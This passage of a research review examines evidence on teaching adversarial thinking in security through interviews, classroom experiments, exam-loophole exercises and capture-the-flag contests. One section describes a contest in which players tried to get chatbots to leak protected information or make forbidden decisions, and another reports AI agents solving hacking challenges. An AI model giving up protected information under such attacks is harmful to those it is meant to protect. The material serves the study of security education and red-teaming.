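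The students' ideas about attackers varied just as much. The cryptography student was used to assuming that the attacker could be any program, while another student admitted that his picture of hackers came from Hollywood. Several thought nobody would bother to attack them. One ran a server at home and could see automated programs constantly trying to break in, which he found "a bit scary", but he trusted his password to keep them out.

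One of the four who raised security or privacy unprompted was a master's student. He saw at once that the app he was designing for students raised ethical questions about their privacy. Yet he later said that he often downloads other people's code and runs it without checking it. If a few thousand people have marked a project as a favorite, he assumes that somebody would have spoken up about any problem, though he added that this was perhaps foolish. Noticing one security risk while taking another looks a lot like the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein found in other professions.

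Developers come across better in online forums. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* examined posts about phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) on two question-and-answer sites. The developers there questioned assumptions and thought adversarially, which the paper likens to the security mindset that professionals had described in interviews. But people who post about phishing are already thinking about an attack. The students in Edinburgh were thinking about calendars, and most developers usually think about ordinary features too.

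### One mindset or several?

In *Against Mindset* (2018), Arne Padmos argued that the security field had come to believe in a single attitude that lets people think like an attacker, despite little evidence that one exists. He proposed several security-related attitudes instead, each linked to the roles people play as they design, build and run a system, and used this framework to suggest what courses should teach.

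Someone who designs a login system needs to be suspicious of her own assumptions. Someone who watches a company's network at night needs the patience to check the four-hundredth alarm as carefully as the first, and the manager who decides which flaws to fix must be willing to leave some unfixed. A good attack exercise should help all three if one attitude underlies their jobs, but if Padmos is right, it may help only the designer, or even make the manager worse at her job.

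Schoenmakers and colleagues published their interviews five years later, and their results partly support him. They describe a mindset with three parts that develop in different ways and have different consequences, which is no longer the single attitude he criticized. But they still treat the parts as belonging together, which conflicts with his account. Their interviews can't show whether someone who is good at monitoring is also likely to be good at investigating and evaluating. All 21 interviewees identify strongly with the mindset, and the most informative people would be those who are good at one part and bad at another. Researchers would need to test the parts separately in a large, mixed group and measure how closely the scores correlate.

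The hackers and testers suggest a third possibility, that knowledge explains much of what people attribute to attitude. Knowledge is unlikely to explain all of it, though, since several of the students who forgot to include security in their plans knew about encryption and attacks.

A loose definition also makes it easy to propose ways of training the mindset. *Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* suggests that foreign language classes could teach it to millions of American students. They may be able to, but nobody can tell whether the classes work until someone specifies what students should be able to do afterwards.

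### The people nobody interviewed

To learn whether practice produces the skill, researchers need to compare the 21 professionals with people who practiced just as much and didn't develop it. Even if all 21 had said they took radios apart as children, that would be weak evidence if most children who did so became ordinary engineers who never think about thieves. People who practiced without developing the skill are hard to find, because they tend to leave the field and wouldn't answer an advertisement for people with a security mindset.

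These accounts also depend on memory. Professionals explaining how they learned to think like attackers may be looking back twenty years, and they tend to remember the experiences that make a good story. Researchers could compare the neonatal nurses' cues with blood tests, but they have no similar way to check someone's account of how her habits of thought developed. Nor does a convincing account show that the intuition is sound, since Hogarth's typhoid doctor could have given one.

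*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, a paper on tests for selecting military recruits, describes a study that found cybersecurity personnel more suspicious than other military personnel. Those who had spent more years in security were also more suspicious. This could be because the work trains people to look for trouble, or because trusting people get bored or unhappy and move to other jobs.

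*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* also describes a study that compared 12 measures of ability, personality and motivation with superiors' ratings of 139 security workers. An orientation towards learning had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.32, and accounted for about 10% of the variation. Skill at detecting errors had a correlation of 0.23. Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings, which is some evidence against the idea that knowledge sets good attackers apart. But the workers did various kinds of security work, and superiors may value reliability more than technical knowledge.

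Researchers could measure recruits' suspiciousness on their first day and then measure the same people again some years later, including those who had quit. This would help separate the effect of the work from the effect of who stays.

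## Classroom experiments in teaching adversarial thinking

Teachers, unlike interviewers, can test people before and after a lesson, and a few have done this for adversarial thinking. Others have given students something to attack, such as a classmate's program or the rules of an exam, and studied the attacks they came up with.

Researchers first had to decide what to measure because, as Hamman and Hopkinson noted in *NSA Cyber Curriculum Development Initiative* (2017), teachers can't write lessons for "thinking like a hacker" or assess the results. The pair had used a psychological theory of intelligence to divide what hackers do into technical knowledge, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning, the ability to anticipate an opponent's actions. Hamman then focused on strategic reasoning because he thought that security courses neglected it and that game theory could teach it fairly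 easily.

### Guessing where the money is

Hamman's textbook, *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, explains the idea with a game of hide-and-seek. One player hides money in one of four boxes in a row, and the other gets a single guess. If both chose at random, the seeker would win a quarter of the time. But 54% of seekers look in the third box, and 45% of hiders put the money there. Only 11% of seekers look in the rightmost box, so hiders would do much better there, but only 22% of them use it. A hider who picks it has thought one step further than most by asking where the seeker will expect the money to be. Game theorists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of such steps.

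*Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* (2017) describes Hamman's classroom experiment. Before and after two hours of basic game theory, students took a test of how well they anticipated other people's strategic choices. They improved by a statistically significant amount, though that doesn't mean the gain was large. One student told Hamman and Hopkinson that game theory helps you react to an opponent "rather than just assuming that he is going to be a complete idiot". *Invitation to Cybersecurity* now calls game theory "a proven way to improve one's strategic reasoning abilities". That seems too strong if the proof is a test before and after two hours of lessons.

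Hamman also turned the lessons into a module for other teachers, with its own test. Katz (2019), in *Adversarial Thinking*, used both with 21 students in a network security course at Georgia Southern University. The module took five class sessions, or six and a quarter hours. In one exercise, students played an Allied general in 1943 who had to guess whether a Japanese fleet would sail north or south of an island.

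In the test, each student advises a company whose old mainframe can't be made secure. Customer data builds up on it from Monday to Friday, and the company moves the data somewhere safer every weekend. An employee might copy the data and sell it, and would get more data by stealing later in the week. The student has 100 hours of auditing to divide among the five days. Spending 40 hours on Tuesday's logs gives a 40% chance of catching a theft that happens on Tuesday.

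To score the answers, the designers of the test had asked 33 computer science undergraduates to play the thief. About 36% of them struck on Tuesday, 46% on Wednesday and 18% on Thursday, and none on Monday or Friday. The company gains 10 points for catching a thief. It loses 1 point for missing a theft on Monday, 2 for Tuesday, and so on up to 5 for Friday. The student's score is the company's average result against the 33 thieves:

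score = Σ aᵢ × [10dᵢ − vᵢ(1 − dᵢ)]

Here aᵢ is the share of thieves who chose day i, dᵢ is the chance of catching a theft on that day, and vᵢ is the number of points lost by missing one. A spreadsheet then converts the score to a scale from 0 to 100.

Dividing the hours evenly gives −0.26 points, or about 43 on that scale. The best answer is to put all 100 hours on Wednesday, which gives 3.16 points, or 100. If a real company did this and the thief found out, he could wait until Friday and take the whole week's data with no risk. So students score well by predicting what 33 undergraduates once did, and a plan can get full marks even if it would fail against anyone who anticipated it.

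Sixteen of the 19 students whose scores Katz could compare did better after the module, and he concluded that it had improved their adversarial thinking. But he had no comparison group, and the students repeated the same exercise after more than six hours of lessons about how people reason in such games. Some would probably have improved just by thinking about it again. In a survey afterwards, 69% agreed that the module was worth the time it took away from network security.

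### Attacking a classmate's program

Students can also show their skill by breaking something a classmate has tried to protect. Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos (2015), in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, studied 75 students in a security course at New York University. The students first had a week to write a defense monitor, a program that controls whether a user may read a file, overwrite it or add to it. The monitor had to handle fiddly cases. For example, if a user who could overwrite a file but not add to it tried to write past its end, the monitor had to allow the part that fit within the existing file and block the rest. In the second week, the students received copies of one another's monitors and wrote programs to get around them.

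Hooshangi and colleagues ran 325 valid attack programs against 61 working monitors, for a total of 19,825 trials. A student's attack score was the share of monitors that the student's programs broke, and scores ranged from 23% to 92%. The defense score was the share of attackers who failed to break the student's monitor. Because each attack either succeeds or fails, these scores are a much better measure than a survey.

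The most powerful attacks exploited an assumption many students hadn't noticed they were making. Some monitors, for instance, kept one set of permissions for all files, which works as long as nobody has two files open at once. An attacker who opened two files could break many monitors with a single script. Students who wrote more attack programs generally broke more monitors, but most of them broke nearly all of those monitors with one program.

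Students who defended well usually attacked well too, but a number of good attackers were poor defenders. This makes sense, since a defender has to think of every hole. Hooshangi and colleagues suggested that teachers might help students more by emphasizing defense.

The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't shown causation, and general programming skill could explain much of the pattern. Students who stored the permissions correctly also avoided simple mistakes elsewhere in their monitors, which looks more like ordinary competence than a special way of thinking. The students who managed to break their own monitors had written poor ones, and their attacks were also the weakest in the class. This result might surprise anyone who believes designers should try to break their own work, but a flawed monitor is easier for anyone to break, including its author.

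The experiment did not test whether practice at breaking alignment schemes helps researchers design better ones, because the students wrote their defenses before practicing attacks and never wrote a second one afterward. People who hope such practice helps may find the results discouraging.

### Beginners who have been told to look

The New York students were near the end of a degree or had already finished one. Young and Krishnamurthi studied beginners in an introductory programming course at Brown University in 2020. Most of the 122 students were in their first year and had little or no security education. Alongside their programming, they read short articles and answered questions in up to three paragraphs each. Seven of the questions called for adversarial thinking in a broad sense. In one, students had to fool a plagiarism detector without changing the meaning of a text, and in another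 they had to describe how someone might abuse the class's online discussion forum.

Students tried to fool the detector by replacing ordinary letters with characters that look the same to a person but not to a computer. Criminals use the same trick in fake web addresses. One student noticed that the forum put a yellow star next to staff names, so a student could pose as staff by adding a star emoji to their surname.

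The two researchers used a rubric to score a sample of 20 to 25 answers to each question. They gave credit for experimenting beyond what the question required, speculating about how the software worked, considering other people's goals or unintended uses, and referring to earlier homework. Of the 163 answers they scored, 114 considered other people's goals or unintended uses, but only 6 referred to earlier homework.

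Young and Krishnamurthi concluded that beginners are fairly strong at adversarial thinking, even about systems they couldn't begin to build. That is encouraging, but several questions explicitly asked for what the rubric rewarded. When students had to say how someone could abuse the forum, 23 of the 24 sampled answers got credit for considering unintended uses. Another question asked students to show how a familiar website forces its users to live in someone else's imagination. It didn't tell them to experiment, for example by opening an account and exploring the site as a different kind of person, and none of the 20 sampled answers got credit for an experiment. The scorers were also the course's professor and a teaching assistant, who acknowledged that they might have been inclined to view their students' work favorably.

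In *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* (2025), Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee watched 15 computer science students each spend an hour securing a simple adventure game while thinking aloud. The game gave players a passcode when they paused so that they could resume later, and the instructions warned that players would try to cheat. One student soon found that the passcode was just the name of the level. He typed in "Ruin of the Ancients" and skipped straight to that level.

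Thirteen of the 15 students recognized some threat to the game, and eight tried an attack. Yet when the researcher asked the students to describe the task in their own words, nine didn't mention security or cheating. Those nine included the only two who had taken a cryptography course. Another of the nine dismissed a possible attack, saying "there are no crazy people" who would try it. Jensen and colleagues didn't judge whether the students' defenses worked, and some clearly wouldn't have. Three students hid the passcode by shifting each letter along the alphabet, a cipher that anyone can break in minutes.

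These results look much better than those of the students who planned an app, few of whom mentioned security or privacy unprompted. The groups and tasks were different, but the warning about cheats probably explains much of the gap. Many students can apparently find weaknesses once they are told to look, so a course may do more good by getting them to look without being told.

### Sixty digits of pi

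The exam on the digits of pi that Yudkowsky's character Coral recommends was real. Conti and Caroland gave it to 20 students on a government course in cyber warfare and described it in *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru* (2011). The students had to write down the first 100 digits from memory, with little warning, and the instructors told them to cheat but said that anyone caught would fail. One student made a false cover for a textbook, with digits in place of some of the text. Another memorized ten digits and made up the other 90, correctly guessing that the instructors would be too lazy to check.

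The instructors caught nobody, although they admit that they didn't try very hard. They wrote that such exercises "provide long term remembrance", but they drew their lessons from watching the students and talking to them afterwards. They didn't report testing what anyone remembered. The student who invented 90 digits got the same encouraging result as everyone else, so even when an exercise has a definite right answer, the quality of the feedback depends on how carefully someone checks the work.

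In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking by Having Students Circumvent Exam Rules* (2024), Bowden, Chothia and colleagues changed the exam so that students would look for gaps in the rules instead of breaking them. They ran it in a third-year security course at the University of Birmingham, for 2% of the course mark. Two weeks beforehand, they announced the question (write the first sixty digits of pi) and published deliberately flawed rules. One rule barred students in the exam room from talking to anyone else in the room, which left them free to talk to someone outside it.

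Students baked a coded version of the digits into a pie, brought in a server, and flew a drone carrying the answer past the window. Of the 64 who described their final method, 48 had used a loophole and 8 had broken a rule without getting caught. Some had asked whether they could write the words "the first 60 digits of pi". Bowden and colleagues agreed that this was a valid reading of the rules, but banned it because it would have made the exercise trivial. On the day of the exam, they also banned a game console after a member of their team had told a student it was allowed. Although the exam was about exploiting rules exactly as written, it still depended on what the organizers thought was in the right spirit.

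All 86 students who took part passed, so the result doesn't show who was good at finding loopholes. Nine of the 64 had relied on overhearing or seeing somebody else's answer, which a drone outside the window made easier. There was no test beforehand and no comparison group. Most students said in the survey that they enjoyed the exam and understood its purpose, but they might have enjoyed it even if it taught them nothing.

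A teacher's anecdote suggests how much the setup matters. *Why don't students hack exams when they can?* describes how Anand told 1,114 students they were welcome to hack their online test and found that only one had, getting full marks with empty answers. Those students could pass by answering the questions, whereas at Birmingham hardly anyone could pass without a trick, and the organizers offered prizes for good ones. Students can also build the attack games themselves, as they did in courses described by Švábenský and colleagues in 2018. A student who builds a game has to decide where to put the weakness and how a player could find it, which is a different exercise from looking for a weakness someone else planted.

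### Adding a control group

In *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset*, Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues (2023) wanted to motivate people who would never work in security. They had 34 office employees play the hacker in a game-like simulation and answer questions on seven-point scales before and after. The employees' ratings of how serious a security breach would be rose by 1.31 points, but their intention to follow security policy rose by only 0.31. The study had no control group, so it's hard to say whether playing the hacker achieved more than a frightening video would have.

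Some newer studies do have a comparison group. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) describes an experiment in which 76 adults had a three-minute lesson on checking for threats that involve AI, while 75 others had a three-minute lesson on software updates, backups and passwords. Both groups then answered questions about realistic scenarios. Giving the second group a lesson of the same length and difficulty was a good choice, since just being made to think about security may improve people's scores. But the test measured only what people understood right after the lesson, and the experimenters left the study of lasting changes in behavior to later research.

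*Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a randomized comparison in which some students saw a flaw inserted into a copy of their own project and others saw the same flaw in a textbook example. The 71 students then answered a survey about the lesson, which doesn't show whether they would catch the flaw in other code. A study at the University of Klagenfurt, *Security Incentivization* (2026), divided 84 students into 14 teams for a semester and rewarded some teams for reducing security problems and others for general code quality. It tested incentives rather than teaching, but it shows that a comparison lasting months is practical in an ordinary course.

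### Four ways to keep score

The studies use the same name for several different things:

| Study | Participants | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz | 21 students | before and after | predictions of other students' choices |
| Hooshangi and colleagues | 75 students | attack against defense | programs broken and protected |
| Young and Krishnamurthi | 122 students | none | rubric scores for written answers |
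| Jensen and colleagues | 15 students | none | threats and defenses mentioned aloud |
| Bowden and colleagues | 86 students | none | passing the exam, and a survey |
| Dalgaard and colleagues | 34 office workers | before and after | ratings of their own attitudes |

Self-report is the weakest of these measures. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026), students practiced deciding whether an AI agent should be allowed to use a package of instructions, settings and code. Before the activity, they were most confident about making the decision itself, but this didn't mean they were well prepared, and their confidence may have come from experience with traditional software. The activity was also flawed because the code in its examples was always harmless, so students could learn to stop checking code and carry that habit into their work. *EduSOC* (2026),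 which tested a simulated security operations center on 50 students, at least measured knowledge as well as confidence.

Scorers using a rubric can credit ideas that no automatic test would detect, but their scores depend on what they think a good answer looks like. Counting broken programs avoids this problem but also measures a lot of programming skill. A test of prediction needs no programming, but a student could do well on it without ever finding a weakness in a system. Nobody has shown that a person who scores well on one of these measures would score well on the others. Even the attack and defense scores in New York diverged, although they came from the same students and the same assignment.

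No study in the table compared students who had practiced adversarial thinking with a group who had spent the time on something else. Katz, Hooshangi, Young, Bowden and their colleagues also did not report testing students again months later, as researchers did in the forecasting tournaments after an hour of training. Hooshangi and colleagues proposed testing for transfer by checking whether students who had written one defense monitor would do better on another with very different content.

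There is a little evidence about transfer from the Brown course. The six references to earlier homework probably understate how often students reused ideas from it, since they were told to be brief and may have used an idea without saying where they got it. On the third assignment, about how websites handle people's names, many more students tried unusual characters than on the plagiarism detector assignment a week or so earlier. Young and Krishnamurthi couldn't tell whether the readings, the class discussion or the feedback was responsible. By the end of the semester the answers were getting worse, and students complained that the questions had become repetitive.

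## Capture-the-flag contests: how they work and what their records show

Unlike most of the classroom experiments, capture-the-flag contests have answers that a computer can check at once. They also leave records of who solved what and when, so they seem like a good place to find out whether practicing attacks makes people better at them.

### One beginner's challenge

*Effectiveness of CTF education* (Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch contest for schools in which one of the first challenges was to identify files by their signatures. A file signature is a short series of bytes at the start of a file that shows the file's type, even if its name is misleading.

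In a challenge like this, the contest website might offer 50 points and a file called notes.txt, with a note that the file won't open properly. The player opens it in a text editor and sees gibberish. She then opens it in a program that displays each byte as a number, and the first four are 89, 50, 4E and 47. The last three are the codes for the letters P, N and G, so the file is probably a renamed PNG picture. She changes .txt to .png, and the file opens as a photo of a whiteboard with "flag{check_the_bytes}" written on it. She types this into the answer box, and the website checks it against the stored flag and adds 50 points to her score on the scoreboard.

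If she had mistyped one letter, the website would usually have displayed only the word "incorrect", the same message it would have shown someone who guessed at random without knowing what a file signature is. So the player gets the rapid and unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs. She learns within a second that her answer is wrong, but she doesn't learn why.

Some contests offer hints. *Hybrid Capture the Flag platform for cybersecurity education*, by Askarov, Mukhanov and colleagues, describes a seven-hour event at which the organizers released timed hints meant to reveal the method but not the answer. More often, the explanation comes after the contest, when players publish their solutions, called write-ups. Michael Debono, who works at OtterSec, a company that sponsors contests, says in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the main point of the contests is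 educational. He says players learn by trying a challenge, failing, and reading how somebody else did it. A write-up provides part of what Ericsson's violin teacher provides, but nobody checks whether the reader has understood it.

### Two kinds of contest

The file challenge belongs to the jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show. Players choose from a board of separate challenges, sorted into categories such as cryptography or forensics, and harder ones are usually worth more points. *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues, 2020) counted 969 contests listed on CTFtime, the main website for such events, between January 2012 and October 2020. Of these, 830 used the jeopardy format and 120 used attack-defense, the other main format.

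In an attack-defense contest, each team defends an identical copy of a small network whose programs contain security holes. A team that finds a hole in its own copy knows that its rivals started with the same one, so it has to fix its own and exploit theirs before they fix them. Teams lose points if they shut down a faulty program to keep attackers out, because the score also depends on keeping the programs running.

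In other contests, students only defend. *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) describes one, the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams run the network of an imaginary small company while volunteers attack it. The teams have to keep the company's services available as well as safe.

Contest players know that there is a flaw to find, and a jeopardy board also shows them roughly what kind it is and, through the points, how hard it will be to find. Attack-defense players have to decide which of several programs to examine, and whether to spend the next hour on a repair or an attack. Those decisions are closer to the judgment a working professional needs. But Debono complains that an attack-defense team needs a handful of people to be competitive, and that results often depend less on who finds the best attacks than on who has prepared the best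 tools or understood the scoring rules.

### Build It, Break It, Fix It

Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) designed a contest, described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, in which players write a secure program from scratch. The other two formats don't require this. In the first round, teams write programs to the same specification and earn points for correctness and speed, as measured by automatic tests. One task was to write a program that logs people entering and leaving the rooms of an art gallery and prevents anyone without the password from reading or altering the log. In the second round, teams look for faults in one another's code, and earn more points for faults that break security than for ordinary mistakes. In the third, the builders repair their programs. If one repair fixes several reported faults, the organizers count them as one, so the builder loses points only once.

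The organizers ran three contests in 2015 with a total of 116 teams. Teams that had built good programs were significantly better than others at finding security faults in their rivals' code. Hooshangi and colleagues also found that their New York students usually attacked well if they had defended well. Shorter programs tended to score better, and teams that knew a wider variety of programming languages wrote more secure code. The fastest programs were in C or C++, but programs in other languages that check types in advance were less likely to have a security flaw.

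In *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make* (2020), Votipka, Fulton and colleagues later analyzed 94 of the submitted programs. They found simple slips in only 21% of them, while 78% had a vulnerability that came from misunderstanding a security concept. For example, a programmer might encrypt the gallery's log correctly but not realize that encryption alone doesn't stop someone from altering it. Telling these programmers to be more careful or suspicious wouldn't have helped much, because they didn't know what to be suspicious of.

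The contest measured building and breaking together well, but like the New York experiment, it doesn't show that practicing either one improves the other. The best builders may simply have been the best programmers, and teams didn't build a second program after practicing attacks.

### What the challenges cover

Švábenský and colleagues studied which parts of a security education the contests provide. They used a program to search 15,963 published write-ups for 1,623 keywords from the same curriculum guidelines that supplied a definition of adversarial thinking. The table shows how the matches divided among the eight areas of the curriculum.

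| Area | Examples | Jeopardy | Attack-defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | encryption, forensics | 28% | 17% |
| Connection | networks and attacks on them | 20% | 33% |
| System | access control, penetration testing | 13% | 11% |
| Software | secure programming | 10% | 15% |
| Organizational | risk management, incident response | 10% | 11% |
| Component | reverse engineering | 9% | 2% |
| Human | deception, authentication | 8% | 9% |
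| Societal | law, government policy | 3% | 2% |

Cryptography accounted for about 15% of all matches. The table gives the human side of security 8%, but that overstates its share, since nearly half of it came from identity management, which is largely about authentication. Yet phishing is one of the most common ways to break into a real organization. The student with the Toyota noticed a weakness in how people at a service desk behave, and a player could spend years on these challenges without encountering anything similar.

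The figures are rough. Only 54% of the write-ups contained any of the keywords, and the ten most common included "log" and "class", which are also everyday programming terms. The attack-defense column is based on only 84 write-ups. Still, other surveys also found that contests concentrate on cryptography, so the general picture is probably right. It makes sense that organizers would prefer puzzles with a definite answer. An encrypted message has one correct solution, but it is hard to write a flag that tests whether someone chose the right flaw to fix.

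In *HackEd*, Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek (2021) compared 31 popular online hacking exercises with principles from research on learning and interviewed the organizers of 15. The exercises did well at matching tasks to what students already knew, sparing them distracting work such as setting up software, and giving them a community to ask for help. Few showed students how each new technique fit into an overall structure of concepts, or prompted them to reflect on how they had solved a problem and where else the method might work. Few tailored feedback to a student's mistake or offered practice in writing secure code. Organizers had good reasons for some of these choices. For example, more realistic challenges give beginners more to keep in mind at once.

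The missing structure and reflection matter more for transfer than anything the exercises did well. A player who gets her flag by renaming a file may remember a trick for pictures. If somebody asks her where else a computer relies on a label that anyone can change, she might think of fake sender addresses in email. In most exercises, players have to think of that question themselves.

### Three days in the Netherlands

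The file-signature contest was part of an attempt to measure whether players learn anything. Meinsma and colleagues, at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, ran a three-day contest for schools across the Netherlands, then repeated it with computer science students at another university. Each day, players got a quiz question and a challenge in each of six categories, and answered questions about their attitudes. The researchers hoped players would improve from day to day.

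The results showed no clear evidence that players improved. Players solved more challenges on the first day than on the third, and some solved fewer each day. Only two did better on the third day than on the second, and neither beat their first-day result.

This is weak evidence that contests don't teach. More than 100 accounts took part, but only 17 people in the first contest and 19 in the second agreed to let the researchers use their data, and groups of students may have shared an account. The later challenges also look harder. In the forensics category, players had to identify a file on the first day and recover files from a corrupted disk image on the third. Someone who learned a lot on the first day could still have solved fewer challenges on the third, and others may have lost interest. Meinsma and colleagues thought that measuring growth would take much longer than three days.

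The players' answers show more clearly why solving a challenge doesn't mean learning from it. Two players in the first contest solved everything. One said she had learned a little on the first day, and the other said she had learned nothing, presumably because the challenges were too easy. A third player, who didn't solve every challenge, also said she had learned nothing. The scoreboard records that a player submitted the right flag, but she may have known the answer beforehand, found it online, guessed it or got it from a friend. A player who scores zero might learn more than any of these players if she spends three hours failing and then reads a write-up.

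Players weren't much better at judging their own level. Some who called themselves beginners did as well as those who called themselves average, and some of the self-described average players beat players who called themselves experienced. Meinsma and colleagues concluded that a contest measures learning the same way a written exam does, and that teachers still have to talk to students or read their write-ups to find out what they understood.

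Two other studies, both cited by Askarov and colleagues, are more encouraging. Schafeitel-Tähtinen and Lazarov (2025) surveyed students at two universities before and after a contest and found significant gains in knowledge, practical skills, confidence and interest, among both novices and more experienced students. But the survey had no comparison group, the same weakness as Katz's test of his students. Cole (2022) did compare contest-style lab exercises with traditional ones, in an introductory security class. Students found the contest-style exercises more engaging and did about equally well in the exam. If that result is typical, contests are a more enjoyable way to teach the same material, which is useful, but it gives no reason to expect a special effect on how people think.

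### The people who leave

Newcomers often get frustrated because many challenges are too hard for them. Meinsma and colleagues cite Chung and Cohen, who found that newcomers struggled to become absorbed in a contest and that less skilled players avoided the challenges with high point values. Avoiding hard challenges is roughly the opposite of deliberate practice, in which a teacher keeps the student working on things she can't quite do.

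Dropping out also distorts contest records, as it does interviews with professionals who stayed in the field. Suppose a hundred people enter their first contest, seventy give up within a year, and the other thirty get better scores every season. The thirty were probably already doing well, and they may also have been taking courses or working in security, so their scores alone don't show that the contests made them better.

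A scoreboard may encourage some participants to leave. *Gamified Cybersecurity Initiatives* (Gwenhure and Nam, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of security training that used game elements such as points, badges and leaderboards. Several reported that leaderboards motivated some people but discouraged those who kept finishing near the bottom. Most of the programs taught ordinary computer users about risks such as phishing, and the review excluded full games and simulations, so its findings apply more to points and rankings than to capture-the-flag contests.

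Gwenhure and Nam worried mainly about novelty. People tend to pay more attention to anything new, and earlier research suggests that the effect lasts about two to four weeks. Five of the 12 studies didn't report how long the training lasted. Among the others, two sessions took three and five minutes, and the longest program took a month, so even that one may have ended before the novelty wore off. All 12 studies reported good results, but only three had a control group, and only one of those three reported its duration. A weekend contest also ends before the novelty wears off, so a survey taken that Sunday evening would probably find participants enthusiastic almost regardless of what they had done.

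### A contest in attacking AI systems

Organizers have recently begun to run contests that target AI systems. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal information it should protect or make a decision it shouldn't. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes the records of a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. The contest had 11 challenges in the jeopardy format.

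| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Registered | 504 |
| Solved at least one challenge | 217 |
| Solved the easiest challenge | 213 |
| Solved the final challenge | 74 |
| Solved all 11 | 72 |

More than half of those who registered solved no challenges. Bozdemir and colleagues count 217 players as active. The median active player solved 10 of the 11 challenges, but only about a third of the active players solved the last one, which required several steps. The researchers see a sharp division between a skilled elite and a large group of less experienced players.

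That division comes partly from how they counted. They defined an active player as someone who had solved at least one challenge, so unsurprisingly 98% of active players solved the easiest one. Of the 124 players with ten or more solves, 73 finished the final challenge, compared with 1 of the 93 players with fewer. But the final challenge counts towards the ten, which makes the gap look larger than if they had grouped players by their results on the other challenges. Available time also affects the results. Of the active players, 47 never started the final challenge, and the records don't show whether they found it too daunting or lacked the time.

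Feedback is also less reliable when the target is an AI system. A chatbot can respond differently to the same message, so a sound approach may fail at first and a poor one may succeed by luck. Some players solved the final challenge without using a feature the organizers had expected them to need. The organizers accepted these solutions because they were grading the outcome, as the Birmingham lecturers mostly did with their exam. The contest still had a ground truth, since a player either obtained the protected information or didn't, but a single success was weaker evidence that she understood the system.

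These records show how skill was distributed over ten days in September, but not whether anyone improved or whether the 72 players who solved everything would be good at anything besides attacking chatbots.

### When software captures the flag

Contest records from before about 2023 at least showed what people could do. Later records may not, because AI agents (programs that can plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision) now solve many of the challenges.

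In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour contest at a university. All 17 challenges were new, so no agent could have found published solutions. The researchers gave 41 of the 95 participants an AI assistant and also ran agents that worked alone. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $96 to run.

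For a while, the best people stayed ahead of AI. In a November 2025 contest, the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team solved 32. However, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). In July 2026, an AI entrant finished only 18th in the general division of Codegate, a major contest in Seoul (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*).

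The models have improved very quickly, though. In an earlier test by the research organization RAND, most people without special expertise struggled to solve a set of challenges even with help from 2025 AI models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) repeated the challenges for *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, and agents available in April 2026 solved each one in under an hour. In December, two OpenAI models beat the hardest cyber range that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks, and attacking one is usually a much bigger task than solving a single challenge.

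Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) points out that capture-the-flag challenges suit AI models especially well. Each challenge is small, self-contained and known to be solvable, and an agent can try as often as the rules allow until it finds the right flag. The same features made the challenges attractive for training people.

It's hard to tell how much AI has already changed the records. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) examined 423 practice machines on the Hack The Box website and recorded how long the first successful player took to gain full control of each. Between 2017 and 2025, the time fell by about 16% a year. On the hardest machines, the median fell from more than 15 hours before the release of ChatGPT to about 5 hours afterwards. But the times were already falling before ChatGPT, only 15 of the hardest machines came out after it, and nobody recorded who had used AI. The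 paper acknowledges that the timing fits an effect of AI but can't prove one. The possible effect of AI also makes it even harder to use these figures as evidence that players were getting better with practice.

In the campus contest, Tang and colleagues found that some participants with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience got competitive scores, while some with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. An employer who hired from the top of that scoreboard would partly be hiring for skill with AI. The employer may want that skill, but it isn't what contest scores used to measure.

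### Learning with the answer a prompt away

A contest that no longer measures skill can still be good practice. Nobody has to use an agent, and the file challenge teaches the same lesson about signatures even if a machine could solve it in seconds. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), by a former member of a leading international team, argues that this overlooks why people practice. Beginners used to see themselves solve more challenges, rise in the rankings and join better teams. If AI users fill the top of the rankings, beginners have a reason to hand the work to AI before they have built the instincts it is replacing. The piece recommends that beginners use practice sites instead, such as picoGym, which has more than 270 exercises and no prizes.

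Tang and colleagues saw both good and bad uses of the AI assistant among novices. Some kept repeating a request, hoping a different answer would be correct, which the researchers call "answer shopping". Others had the assistant explain concepts they were missing, and then solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have attempted. *HackEd* found that most exercises lacked this kind of help, feedback that fits the student's own mistake. But as the contest went on, many teams that had planned to work alongside the assistant gave it whole tasks instead. A student with no deadline or scoreboard might have been more patient. The researchers didn't test what anyone could do afterwards without the assistant. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) notes that teachers still lack validated ways to design and evaluate contests that allow AI.

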